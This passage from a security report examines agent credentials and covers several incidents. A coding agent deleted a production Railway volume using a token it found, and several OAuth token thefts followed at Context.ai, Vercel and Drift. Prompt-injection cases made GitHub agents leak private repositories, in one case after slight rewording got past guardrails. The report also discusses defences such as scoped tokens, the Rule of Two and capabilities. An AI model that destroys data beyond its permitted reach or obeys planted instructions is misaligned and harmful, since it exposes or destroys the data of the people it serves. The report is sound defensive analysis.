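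4. If the request is on the list, the broker attaches the token, sends the request to Railway and returns the result without the token.

The broker adds the limit on operations that Railway's token lacks. Step 3 is essential because a broker that forwards any request would have forwarded the deletion. Programs send every Railway operation to the same web address, so the broker has to read the command inside each request to distinguish a domain change from a deletion. The broker can't stop an agent that finds another copy of the token and contacts Railway directly.

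Collecting many secrets in one place creates a new target. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway itself and decrypted stored customer variables, which often contain keys for other services, in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker began by stealing a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway had meant it only for completing builds, but another internal system didn't enforce that limit. It accepted the credential as a trusted client and let the attacker read records of other customers' builds. A broker for one team holds far fewer secrets than a hosting company, but whoever breaks into it gets all of them.

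If Crane's token had expired an hour after he changed the domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it, though the agent could still have obtained a new one if it had access to a refresh token or a stored login.

Separate accounts for staging and production would also have helped. A Railway account token can do no more than the account's owner, so a token from an account that belongs only to the staging workspace can't delete a production volume. A small company needs little more than a second login to set this up. But the PocketOS agent was working in staging, and it reached production because a file it could open contained a production token. An agent that works on staging should therefore also run on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that contains no production credentials.

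### Deletion that can be undone

Railway changed `volumeDelete` within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that a volume deleted through the API (the interface that programs use to control Railway) can now be restored for 48 hours, like one deleted in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups. He says the agent used a "legacy endpoint", but immediate deletion was a documented feature, and the employee who answered antjanlaban had quoted the API documentation's warning that deletion was permanent. That warning was still in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* in August 2026, although the change had made it out of date.

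This change would have helped PocketOS more than any of Railway's others. It works regardless of which token the caller has and whether the caller is an agent, a script or an engineer. PocketOS would still have had an outage, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have restored the volume the same afternoon. The 48 hours may be too short for a company whose systems nobody monitors at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed.

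The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted. An agent with the database's own password can still empty every table without deleting the volume, and PocketOS would then need a backup again. The delay does not prevent confidential data from being copied.

### Railway's tool server

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its remote tool server instead of calling the API with a token from a file. The user logs in through a browser and selects which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the server uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server has a predefined set of tools.

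A fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do, but how much it protects depends on which tools are on it. In May 2026, Railway's short list included two powerful ones. `railway-agent` passes a request in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent, and `accept-deploy` applies changes that are waiting for review. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent leaves destructive changes, such as removing a database, for a user to review. Based on these descriptions, an agent could ask `railway-agent` to remove a database and then approve the removal itself with `accept-deploy`, unless something else stopped it.

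That something is mainly a confirmation prompt. The server labels destructive tools, and Railway notes that clients will show the prompt before running them if they respect the labels, but it won't appear if a client ignores them. In the same documentation, Railway advises users to review destructive actions before approving them. Its examples include `remove_volume`, a tool in the version of the server that runs on the user's own machine. The advice suggests that agents may attempt destructive actions the user doesn't want.

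The tool list, like AWS's labels, has no effect on requests sent straight to the API, which is how the PocketOS agent sent its request. Abdelwahab presents the server as a way to work without tokens on disk, but the default connection has since changed. It now runs through Railway's command-line program and, according to Railway, reuses that program's existing login. The editor's settings no longer contain a long-lived key, which is an improvement, but an agent that can run commands may be able to use the login outside the server.

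OAuth avoids the stored command-line login, but it lets the user select workspaces and projects, not environments. The server doesn't accept project tokens, the only kind that Railway ties to a single environment. A customer who wants an agent using this server to reach only staging therefore needs to keep staging in a separate project.

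## Access granted to an outside AI tool: Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel is an American company that hosts websites and applications. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys. The attacker came in through Context.ai, a small company whose AI office software a Vercel employee had connected to a Google work account. The attacker used stolen access that the employee had given Context.ai's agents, and nobody has reported that the agents themselves did anything wrong. In the AWS and PocketOS cases, an agent reportedly sent the harmful request itself.

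### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Agents in the suite built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in the user's other applications. A user who wanted this for Google gave the suite access through OAuth, and the suite kept the tokens. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) and a bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give this sequence:

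1. In March 2026, an intruder got into the AWS environment behind the suite. Context.ai noticed, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, and closed both the environment and the product.
2. Before the closure, the intruder "likely" took OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
3. With one of these tokens, the intruder took over a Vercel employee's account at Google Workspace, Google's email and file service for companies.
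4. From there the intruder got into the employee's Vercel account.
5. The intruder then moved through Vercel's internal systems, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, though only those of a class that Vercel calls non-sensitive.

The companies agree on this outline, but Context.ai says only that the intruder "appears" to have used a stolen token, and Vercel doesn't explain step 4 in its bulletin. An OAuth token lets a program fetch data from Google. It isn't a login to Google or Vercel, so the attacker needed something more. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an outside reconstruction, lists single sign-on, passwords found in email or files, and another connected tool as possibilities. If the token gave access to email, the attacker might also have requested a password reset and taken the link from the inbox. Vercel declined to answer questions, according to CyberScoop's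 *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

How the intruder first got into Context.ai is also uncertain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces it to February, when Lumma, a program that steals saved logins, infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who was looking for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock sells this kind of intelligence, and calls the infection only the "likely" origin. The stolen logins it names are for Google Workspace and three other services, not AWS, so how the intruder got from the infected computer to the AWS environment is still a guess. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention it.

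| What the attacker reached | Credential | What it allowed | A limit that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai's AWS environment | Not disclosed; perhaps a login that malware stole | Copying users' OAuth tokens | Revoking the login soon after the infection |
| The employee's Google Workspace account | An OAuth token stored by the suite | Not disclosed, but broad | A narrower scope, an administrator's veto, or earlier revocation |
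| The employee's Vercel account | Not disclosed | Entry to a Vercel environment | Perhaps a second login factor that doesn't depend on the Google account |
| Customers' variables | The Vercel account, then steps that Vercel hasn't described | Listing and decrypting non-sensitive variables | No route from one employee's account to customers' plain text |
| Customers' other services | Keys and passwords in the variables | Whatever each key permits | Write-only variables, or narrow and short-lived keys |

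### Why the token still worked

When the employee connected the suite to Google, signing in opened a browser session and consenting created a grant. The session ends when the user logs out or it expires. The grant is Google's record that a particular application may use particular parts of an account, and it lasts until somebody cancels it or Google's rules end it. The application usually holds a refresh token for the grant so that it can keep access while the user is away, for example when an agent compiles a report overnight.

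Using the grant requires no new login. When the application exchanges its refresh token for an access token, it sends Google a secret that identifies the application, not the user. Google shows no login page, so there is nowhere to ask for a password or a second factor. The employee passed those checks once, on the day of consent. Trend Micro adds that OAuth tokens survive password changes and that companies rarely review them. (Some services do cancel certain grants when the password changes, but a user who has forgotten about a tool has no reason to change a password because of it.)

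Neither company says whether the thief took a refresh token or an access token, which would normally have expired within about an hour. An intruder inside the application's servers could probably also find the secret that identifies the application, which is needed to use a refresh token.

Context.ai's shutdown of its AWS environment did not invalidate tokens already stolen from it, because Google checks the tokens and still treated the grant as valid. Context.ai could have revoked every user's token when it closed the product, but its statement mentions no revocation in March. The company says it learned of the theft only in April, partly from Vercel. Revocation in March might still have come too late, since Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to that month.

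In March, Context.ai warned one customer it had identified as affected. Vercel wasn't a customer, but one of its employees had signed up for a self-service Context.ai product. The companies therefore had no contract, and Context.ai may have had no obvious contact at Vercel. Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a supplier and reviewing it before approval and periodically afterward. That is sensible, but a company first has to know which applications its employees have connected.

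### "Allow All"

Context.ai says that the employee used a Vercel enterprise account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let this happen. Vercel mentions neither point in its bulletin and says the incident began at Context.ai. CyberScoop notes that each company at least partly blames the other. Both have grounds to do so, because Context.ai lost the token and Vercel's settings apparently let an outside company hold it.

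Three decisions set the scope of a grant like this one. If $A(c)$ is again the set of permissions that the account holds, then the token can do

$$P(c) = A(c) \cap Q \cap U \cap W,$$

where $Q$ is what the application requests, $U$ is what the user agrees to, and $W$ is what the company's administrator lets the application have. A user who allows everything makes $U$ at least as large as $Q$, so the user's decision removes nothing. If the administrator hasn't restricted the application, $W$ removes nothing either, and what remains is $A(c) \cap Q$. In effect, Context.ai decided how much of the employee's account its agents could use.

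Even with "Allow All" permissions, the token gave access only to the Vercel Google data that the employee could reach, and only to the kinds of data that the suite had requested. Neither company has published a list of what the suite requested.

Averlon, a security company, points out that consent screens often present scopes as a row of checkboxes. A user trying out a new agent has little information for choosing among them, and leaving a box unticked may cause the agent to fail at a later task. The maker of a general-purpose agent has the same reason to request many scopes at the start.

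A Google Workspace administrator can take the decision away from users by changing the setting for unreviewed third-party applications to "Don't allow", which stops employees from connecting them. The administrator then marks each approved application as Trusted, Limited or restricted to specific Google data. Averlon says that this change alone would have prevented the employee from authorizing Context.ai. That is true unless an administrator had already reviewed and approved Context.ai, which is plausible for a young company with a useful product. The setting also creates a queue of requests, and employees who don't want to wait may copy company documents into a personal account, where the administrator can't see them.

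Administrators can also check for existing grants. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application because the compromise might affect the application's hundreds of users across many organisations. Hudson Rock explains how to filter the list of connected applications in Google's administration console by that identifier.

### Two classes of variable

Vercel's customers use environment variables to give their programs settings such as a database's address and password. At the time of the breach, customers could mark a variable as sensitive. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the company encrypted all variables but could decrypt sensitive values only during builds, when it assembles the customer's program. Anyone with access to the project could still read the other values in the dashboard.

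Trend Micro's comparison of the two classes lists non-sensitive variables as unencrypted in storage and cites Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive. But in the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Rauch said that Vercel stores all customer variables "fully encrypted at rest". This fits the bulletin, which describes an attacker decrypting them. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk or copies a database, but not against a request for the plain text from an account the system trusts, because the system then decrypts the value itself.

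The attacker seems not to have accessed the values classed as sensitive. VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that they were accessed, and the entry in Trend Micro's table is "Appears not". A lack of evidence in Vercel's own logs does not prove this, but the design gives some reason to believe it, since the dashboard could not show a sensitive value again once it was saved.

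The customer's program still has to read sensitive values, so someone who can change its code can make it send them elsewhere. Vercel now blanks out secret values of at least 32 characters in build logs, according to its *Config and Secret environment variables*. This hides long keys that are logged by accident, but a 20-character database password would still appear.

Customers had to mark each sensitive variable, and Trend Micro blames this default for much of the damage. Vercel quickly changed its command-line tool, which, according to release notes from about 20 April, stores new production variables as sensitive unless the user opts out. By late August, Vercel had replaced the old setting with a choice between Config, which stays readable, and Secret, which users can replace but not read back.

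The choice is clearer, but a developer can still save a key as Config. Vercel used to offer companies a policy that forced every new production variable to be sensitive. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains that the company deprecated this policy because it also covered ordinary settings that people need to read. The new optional policy requires a secret to have different values in production and test environments. A key taken from a test environment then doesn't give access to production, provided that the service that accepts the key also separates the two environments.

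### Keys to other services

The attacker's effective authority extended beyond Vercel. Every readable variable that held a working credential added whatever that credential permitted, as key B and password C did in the earlier example of the agent reading a repository. According to Trend Micro, customers commonly store database passwords, cloud keys, payment keys, tokens for publishing code and keys for AI models. It estimates that a project has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials at Vercel. The estimate is too high because it counts every variable as a credential and many are only settings, but even a tenth of it would mean replacing 50 to 150 credentials quickly.

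Vercel can't revoke most of these keys, because other companies issued them. It warned customers that deleting a project, or even their account, doesn't make a stolen key safe. *Using Upstash on Vercel?* (Kavlak, 2026) told customers of Upstash, another service that developers connect to Vercel, to replace their Upstash credentials as well.

To replace a key, the customer creates a new one at the service that issued the old key, stores it at Vercel, redeploys the program, and then cancels the old key. Trend Micro points out that existing deployments keep the old value until someone redeploys them. If the customer cancels the old key before redeploying, the running program breaks. The thief can keep using the old key until it is canceled.

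One customer said that OpenAI warned him of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, and that the key existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unverified report, and the report doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. If the report is accurate, somebody had the key before customers knew to replace it.

Vercel later found a small number of additional compromised accounts but, as CyberScoop noted, gave no total. It also found some accounts with signs of compromise that it considers unrelated to the April incident. Rauch, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai and that there were signs of malware spreading to computers in search of keys to Vercel and other providers. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

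### The Drift theft of August 2025

Eight months before Vercel's disclosure, another group used tokens stored by an AI product to steal data from far more companies. The product was Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google, describes how an attacker used Drift's OAuth tokens to export data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that the attacker's main purpose was to collect credentials.

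Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but this is not a count of those that lost data. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they took the tokens in those months, the tokens still worked in August.

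Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website, published the most detailed account from a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and spent part of the next few days exploring it. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. It saw no sign of misuse and replaced them all.

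Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors contact it. The credential let its holder list every type of record, count users and export every support case. Drift may have had features that needed some of this access, but a tool that passes on a visitor's question has little need to export years of other people's support cases. The attacker would have had to copy cases in smaller pieces without permission for bulk export, and could not have copied old cases without permission to read them.

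The attacker also took tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google said these tokens couldn't open any other account at the same company. But in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the integration had its own account, which could read everyone's cases. Access granted by one person usually exposes less than access granted by a whole company, although at Vercel an attacker was able to get from one person's account to customers' secrets.

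Administrator approval keeps out unknown applications, but it would probably have done little against the Drift theft because it doesn't protect an approved application's tokens. Drift was a business product that companies had chosen to connect, and the theft's victims included security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

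### Making a stolen token less useful

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a token, even if nobody notices the theft. A short lifetime helps only if the token expires before the thief finishes, and the export of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes. The other defences are meant to stop the thief from using the token at all, or from renewing it.

**Refresh token rotation** replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it:

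1. The client sends refresh token R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The authorization server marks R1 as used.
2. If a thief sends R1 afterwards, the authorization server finds it already marked. It can't tell which caller is the rightful one, so it cancels the whole grant, including R2.
3. If the thief sends R1 first, the thief gets R2. The client still has R1, and its next attempt to renew triggers the same cancellation.

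Rotation detects a theft only if the rightful client keeps requesting new tokens. Context.ai closed its product in March. A thief who held the newest refresh token at that point could have kept exchanging it indefinitely, because no other caller would have presented an old one. Rotation also does little against an intruder who is still inside the client's servers and can copy each new token as it arrives.

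Revocation ends the grant whoever holds the token. The user, the administrator, the application's maker or the service can do it, but one of them first has to know that something is wrong. As at AWS, it may not take effect at once, because an existing access token can keep working until it expires. It also can't reach what the thief has already copied: cancelling Drift's tokens did nothing to the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases. And people forget to do it. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported that attackers had used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and then publish a malicious software package. (LiteLLM is a program that passes requests on to language models.)

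Key-bound tokens address the weakness of bearer tokens directly, by making the caller prove possession of a private key. One method is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession:

1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key with its request for a token and signs the request with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the access token to a fingerprint of the public key.
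3. For every later request, the client signs a short statement containing the request's method, its address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The resource server checks the signature against the key tied to the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature.

Mutual TLS serves the same purpose when the client opens the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The resource server accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

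Either method might have protected the Vercel employee, depending on where the suite kept its private key. If the key had been in a file beside the tokens, the intruder could have copied both. Some hardware can sign with a key but never releases it. With that hardware, the intruder could have made signatures only while inside Context.ai's systems, and closing the AWS environment in March would have made the stolen tokens useless. Google would also have had to check the signatures, since an application can't bind its tokens to a key unless the service supports it.

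Cloudflare recommends a cruder version of the same idea, which is to accept an integration's credential only from the supplier's own internet addresses. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from rented machines at AWS and DigitalOcean. Accepting only Salesloft's addresses would presumably have blocked those logins, but not an attacker's logins from inside Salesloft's network.

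Vercel now sells a product, Vercel Connect, that lets customers stop storing long-lived tokens themselves. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026), in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, argue that a vault makes a token harder to steal but "no less dangerous once stolen". With Connect, a program requests a short-lived token when it needs one and proves its identity with credentials that Vercel issues to each deployment. For a service such as GitHub, the request can limit the token to reading a single repository. A thief who copies such a token gets little from it. But Connect also renews access automatically, so some system must still hold standing access to GitHub, and that system presumably belongs to Vercel. An attacker who got into it would be in the same position as the intruder at Context.ai, but with grants from many more companies.

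## A valid token turned to an attacker's purpose: agents on GitHub

The intruders in the Vercel and Drift cases had to steal a token before using it. An attacker can sometimes get the program that holds the token to send the request instead. The service then receives a valid credential from its usual holder, so defences such as binding a token to a private key don't help.

### The confused deputy

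The name for such a program comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can execute. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in a system directory called SYSX, because it kept statistics there. A customer could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The incident went like this:

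1. A customer learned that Tymshare's billing records were in a SYSX file called BILL.
2. The customer ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
3. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy doesn't blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when written. The compiler's programmers could have made it reject every file in SYSX, but some users might have had legitimate access to files there. Rejecting only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission for SYSX and the permissions of whoever ran it, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for choosing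 between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker needs only a place to write, such as an issue in a public repository.

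This makes the agent a confused deputy. A stranger can't read a company's private repositories, but the company's agent may be able to, and the token GitHub checks doesn't show who prompted the request. Agents are harder to fix than Hardy's compiler, because Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, and could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such lines of code, so even if GitHub let an agent choose between its user's authority and a stranger's, a misled model could choose the wrong one.

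Security researchers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) argues that the same fix can't work for prompt injection, because people intend their input to a model as an instruction. That is true of the user's own request but not of a GitHub issue that the agent only has to summarise. Developers can label the issue as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

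### Private data in a public pull request

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated such an attack through GitHub's tool server. The company, which sells security software for agents, set up a test user who had one public repository and several private ones, and who had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the server. Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue in the public repository, and the user then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

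The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The agent disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach all this because the tool server works through the user's account. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and propose changes to the public one, so every request passed GitHub's checks. Invariant Labs therefore says that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server. A shorter token lifetime wouldn't have helped either, because the misuse happened while the user was working with the agent.

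Claude Desktop users must confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company recommends a rule that limits each session to one repository. Its software compares each tool call with the earlier ones and blocks any that names a different repository or owner. This would have stopped the agent from opening the private repositories after reading the public issue. But neither this rule nor the tool server's read-only mode restricts an agent that can read the token and contact GitHub directly.

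### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a job in ordinary language and have an agent do it automatically when something happens in a repository. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported that researchers at Noma Security had used a public issue to make such an agent publish private files. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the issue's title and text, post a comment in reply, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

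An outsider with no access to the organisation could launch the attack just by opening an issue. In Noma's test, an automated process assigned the issue. The agent then fetched the README file (a project's introductory page) from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. Unlike in the 2025 demonstration, no user had to ask the agent to look at the issues.

Levi presents this as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more of the blame on the workflow's permissions. It reports that Noma tested only its own repositories, and that GitHub already advised developers to use least privilege. GitHub's built-in guardrails blocked the malicious instruction when it was stated plainly, but the agent followed it after a small change in wording. An attacker can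 keep rewording an instruction until it works, but no wording could have made the agent leak a private repository if the workflow hadn't had permission to read it.

GitHub gives each workflow run a built-in token that normally covers only the workflow's own repository. A developer who wants the agent to read other repositories has to supply a broader credential. Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, GitHub hadn't added the warning when the finding became public and didn't respond to questions from The Register.

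GitHub released the product for general use on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, describes its protections, without saying which of them, if any, GitHub added because of GitLost:

- Agents have read-only permissions by default. This wouldn't have prevented the leak if a developer had still given the workflow read access to private repositories and a way to post comments.
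- One job scans the agent's proposed changes and a separate job applies them. This keeps the permission to write away from the agent, but the second job will still publish private text if the scan misses it.
- A workflow's author can require a person to approve each write. A reviewer who reads each reply would probably notice a private file in it.
- Isolated environments called enclaves are meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. They address the problem most directly, but Rojas cites no tests of how well they work.

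GitHub keeps outsiders from reading private repositories directly, but it doesn't control what an authorised reader does with the contents. Companies used to rely on employees not to publish them. The block on outsiders is a security boundary, so a technology executive quoted by InfoQ went too far in concluding that a private repository was never one, only an organisational boundary that held while every reader was an employee.

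### What a narrower token would have blocked

The running example used by Parkinson and colleagues has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The agent has to summarise the issues in a public one, A, which takes two read-only tools. The classic token covers 40 or so tools across all 50 repositories, or very roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. Sixteen of the tools can write, so about 800 of those combinations (16 × 50) allow writing.

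An attack like Invariant Labs' needs a tool that reads a private repository and a tool that writes to a public one. The summary needs neither, so a fine-grained token that can only read issues in A blocks both steps. The table compares this token with others that the user might create, where P is one of the private repositories.

| Token | Private repositories it can read | Can it write to A? | What an injected instruction could do with it |
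|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, `repo` scope | All 48 | Yes | Publish the contents of any private repository |
| Fine-grained, reads issues in A | None | No | Distort the summary |
| Fine-grained, reads and writes in A | None | Yes | Change A's code |
| Fine-grained, reads A and P | P | No | Read P, but not publish it through GitHub |
| Fine-grained, reads and writes in A and P | P | Yes | Publish P, but not the other 47 |

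haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that a personal access token may let an agent create a new public repository and copy private code into it. An attacker therefore doesn't always need an existing public repository, and a developer whose repositories are all private still needs to check what the token can create.

The token in the second row is enough for the summary, but repairing a failing build in A requires the token in the third row. If the repair depends on code in P, the agent also needs to read P. A user who keeps widening the same token ends up with the one in the last row, which grants all the access the attack requires, although each permission was necessary for some task. Making a new token for each task keeps permissions from accumulating, but few people will do that by hand several times a day, and software that selects the scope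 automatically can choose wrongly.

Even a token that grants only the permissions its task needs can be misused. An agent that repairs A's build must be able to change A's code, and a stranger's text could lead it to insert malicious code that A's users then run. The token's scope can allow the agent to write to A, but it can't ensure that the code is good. *GitInject* (2026) describes a tool for testing such attacks on real GitHub workflows, where agents that review strangers' code often hold elevated permissions.

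### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identifies a "lethal trifecta" in GitHub's tool server: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Each is ordinary by itself. An agent that summarises private code has the first, one that reads public issues has the second, and one that posts release notes has the third. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

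According to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), hidden prompts could make GitHub's chat assistant leak private code through images. To display an image, software requests it from a web address, and the address can contain data. GitHub responded by stopping the assistant from displaying images. Hidden prompts could presumably still mislead the assistant, but it could no longer send out data that way.

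Reviewers who check credentials one at a time can miss what those credentials allow in combination. Suppose an agent has one token that only reads P and another that only writes to A. A reviewer might approve both because each looks narrow, but together they let the agent copy P into A. The data may also leave through another company's service, since GitHub can't detect that an agent with a read-only GitHub token can also send email. Reviewers therefore have to consider everything the agent can do with all its access combined.

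Parkinson and colleagues would have their central issuer of credentials enforce this, based on a rule from Meta called the Agents Rule of Two. They label permissions $U$ if they expose the agent to untrusted input, $S$ if they give access to sensitive data, and $X$ if they let it communicate externally or change something. If $\Pi_t$ is the set of labels on every permission the agent has held since its session began, the issuer refuses any request that would break the condition

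$$\{U, S, X\} \not\subseteq \Pi_t.$$

The labels remain after a permission expires because private text the agent has read is still in its context, the text the model works from. Otherwise, an agent could read a private repository, give up the permission, and then ask for permission to publish. In the proposal's simulation, a misled agent gains read access to eight private repositories before a separate spending limit stops it. The issuer refuses the agent's first attempt to open a public pull request, and refuses a second attempt about 15 minutes after the agent has lost access to the private repositories. The simulation uses parameters chosen to illustrate the rule, so it isn't evidence of how well the rule would work in practice.

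Some legitimate work needs all three properties, such as moving a private bug fix into a public repository with an agent that also reads public issues. The proposal would require the owner's approval for each such use, or a trusted step that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session. It also depends on correct labels. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no external channel, the issuer will allow the combination the rule is meant to block. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, untrusted text could lead it to damage a public repository that contains no secrets.

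### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's own solution was to have programs request access with capabilities. Most services instead use access lists, which record who may do what to each resource. When a caller names a resource, the service checks whether that caller has permission. A capability combines the name and the permission in one unforgeable reference. It lets a program use a file, which the program couldn't do with the file's name alone.

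With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file and no general permission for SYSX. The customer would have passed the compiler another capability for the debugging output. A customer without access to BILL would have had no capability for that file to pass. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to get a similar result on an ordinary Unix system by having a launcher with limited permissions open the output file and hand the compiler the open file instead of its name.

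The same arrangement would suit the agent that summarises issues. The user's software would give it a capability for reading A's issues and nothing else. If an issue contained an instruction to open P, the agent would learn P's name but could not open P without a capability for it. By contrast, a tool server with a classic token turns any repository name the model writes into a request with the user's full authority. A fine-grained token is in between, because it limits the agent to certain repositories but works for any of them that the model names.

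*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities because Semgrep expects agents to create more confused deputies. Programmers have known about capabilities for decades, but most services still use access lists. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes this partly to academic tribalism and engineers' wariness of novelty. There are also substantive objections to capabilities.

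Capabilities do more than rearrange the information in access lists. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that the two systems are fundamentally different. Both can be shown in a table with a row for each resource and a column for each agent, where an access list is a row and an agent's capabilities are a column (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*). But the table leaves out what a caller has to present, which was what mattered at Tymshare.

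In practice, a capability token can be harder to cancel than an entry in an access list, which an administrator can delete. A service that can verify a token without contacting anyone has no way to detect that someone has revoked it. Subramanian and Sengupta would usually have the service check online, accepting the delay this adds to each request. Unless the issuer keeps records, it is also harder to find out who can open a given file, because no single list shows everyone who holds a capability for it.

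Capabilities are also hard to add to an existing system. Hardy's team built capability systems that were smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. But Hardy warns that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. GitHub and most other services that agents use already have accounts, roles and tokens. A company can put a capability layer in front of these services, but an agent that finds an ordinary token can bypass the layer.

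Finally, capabilities don't stop an agent from misusing the access they grant. For the private bug fix, the user would have to give the agent capabilities to read P and write to A. Text in a public issue could then lead it to publish the rest of P, although it still couldn't open the other 47 private repositories.

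## How a tool server checks its caller: the Model Context Protocol

In the GitHub attacks, GitHub could check the token the tool server sent but not who was using the server. A tool server therefore needs its own way to decide whose calls to accept. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, contains rules for this. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, although automated builds presumably account for many of them.

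Each version of the protocol is named after its release date. The protocol began as a way to connect programs on one computer, so the first version didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The March 2025 version adopted OAuth, and later versions added stricter checks. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol project plans to release the next on 30 March 2027.

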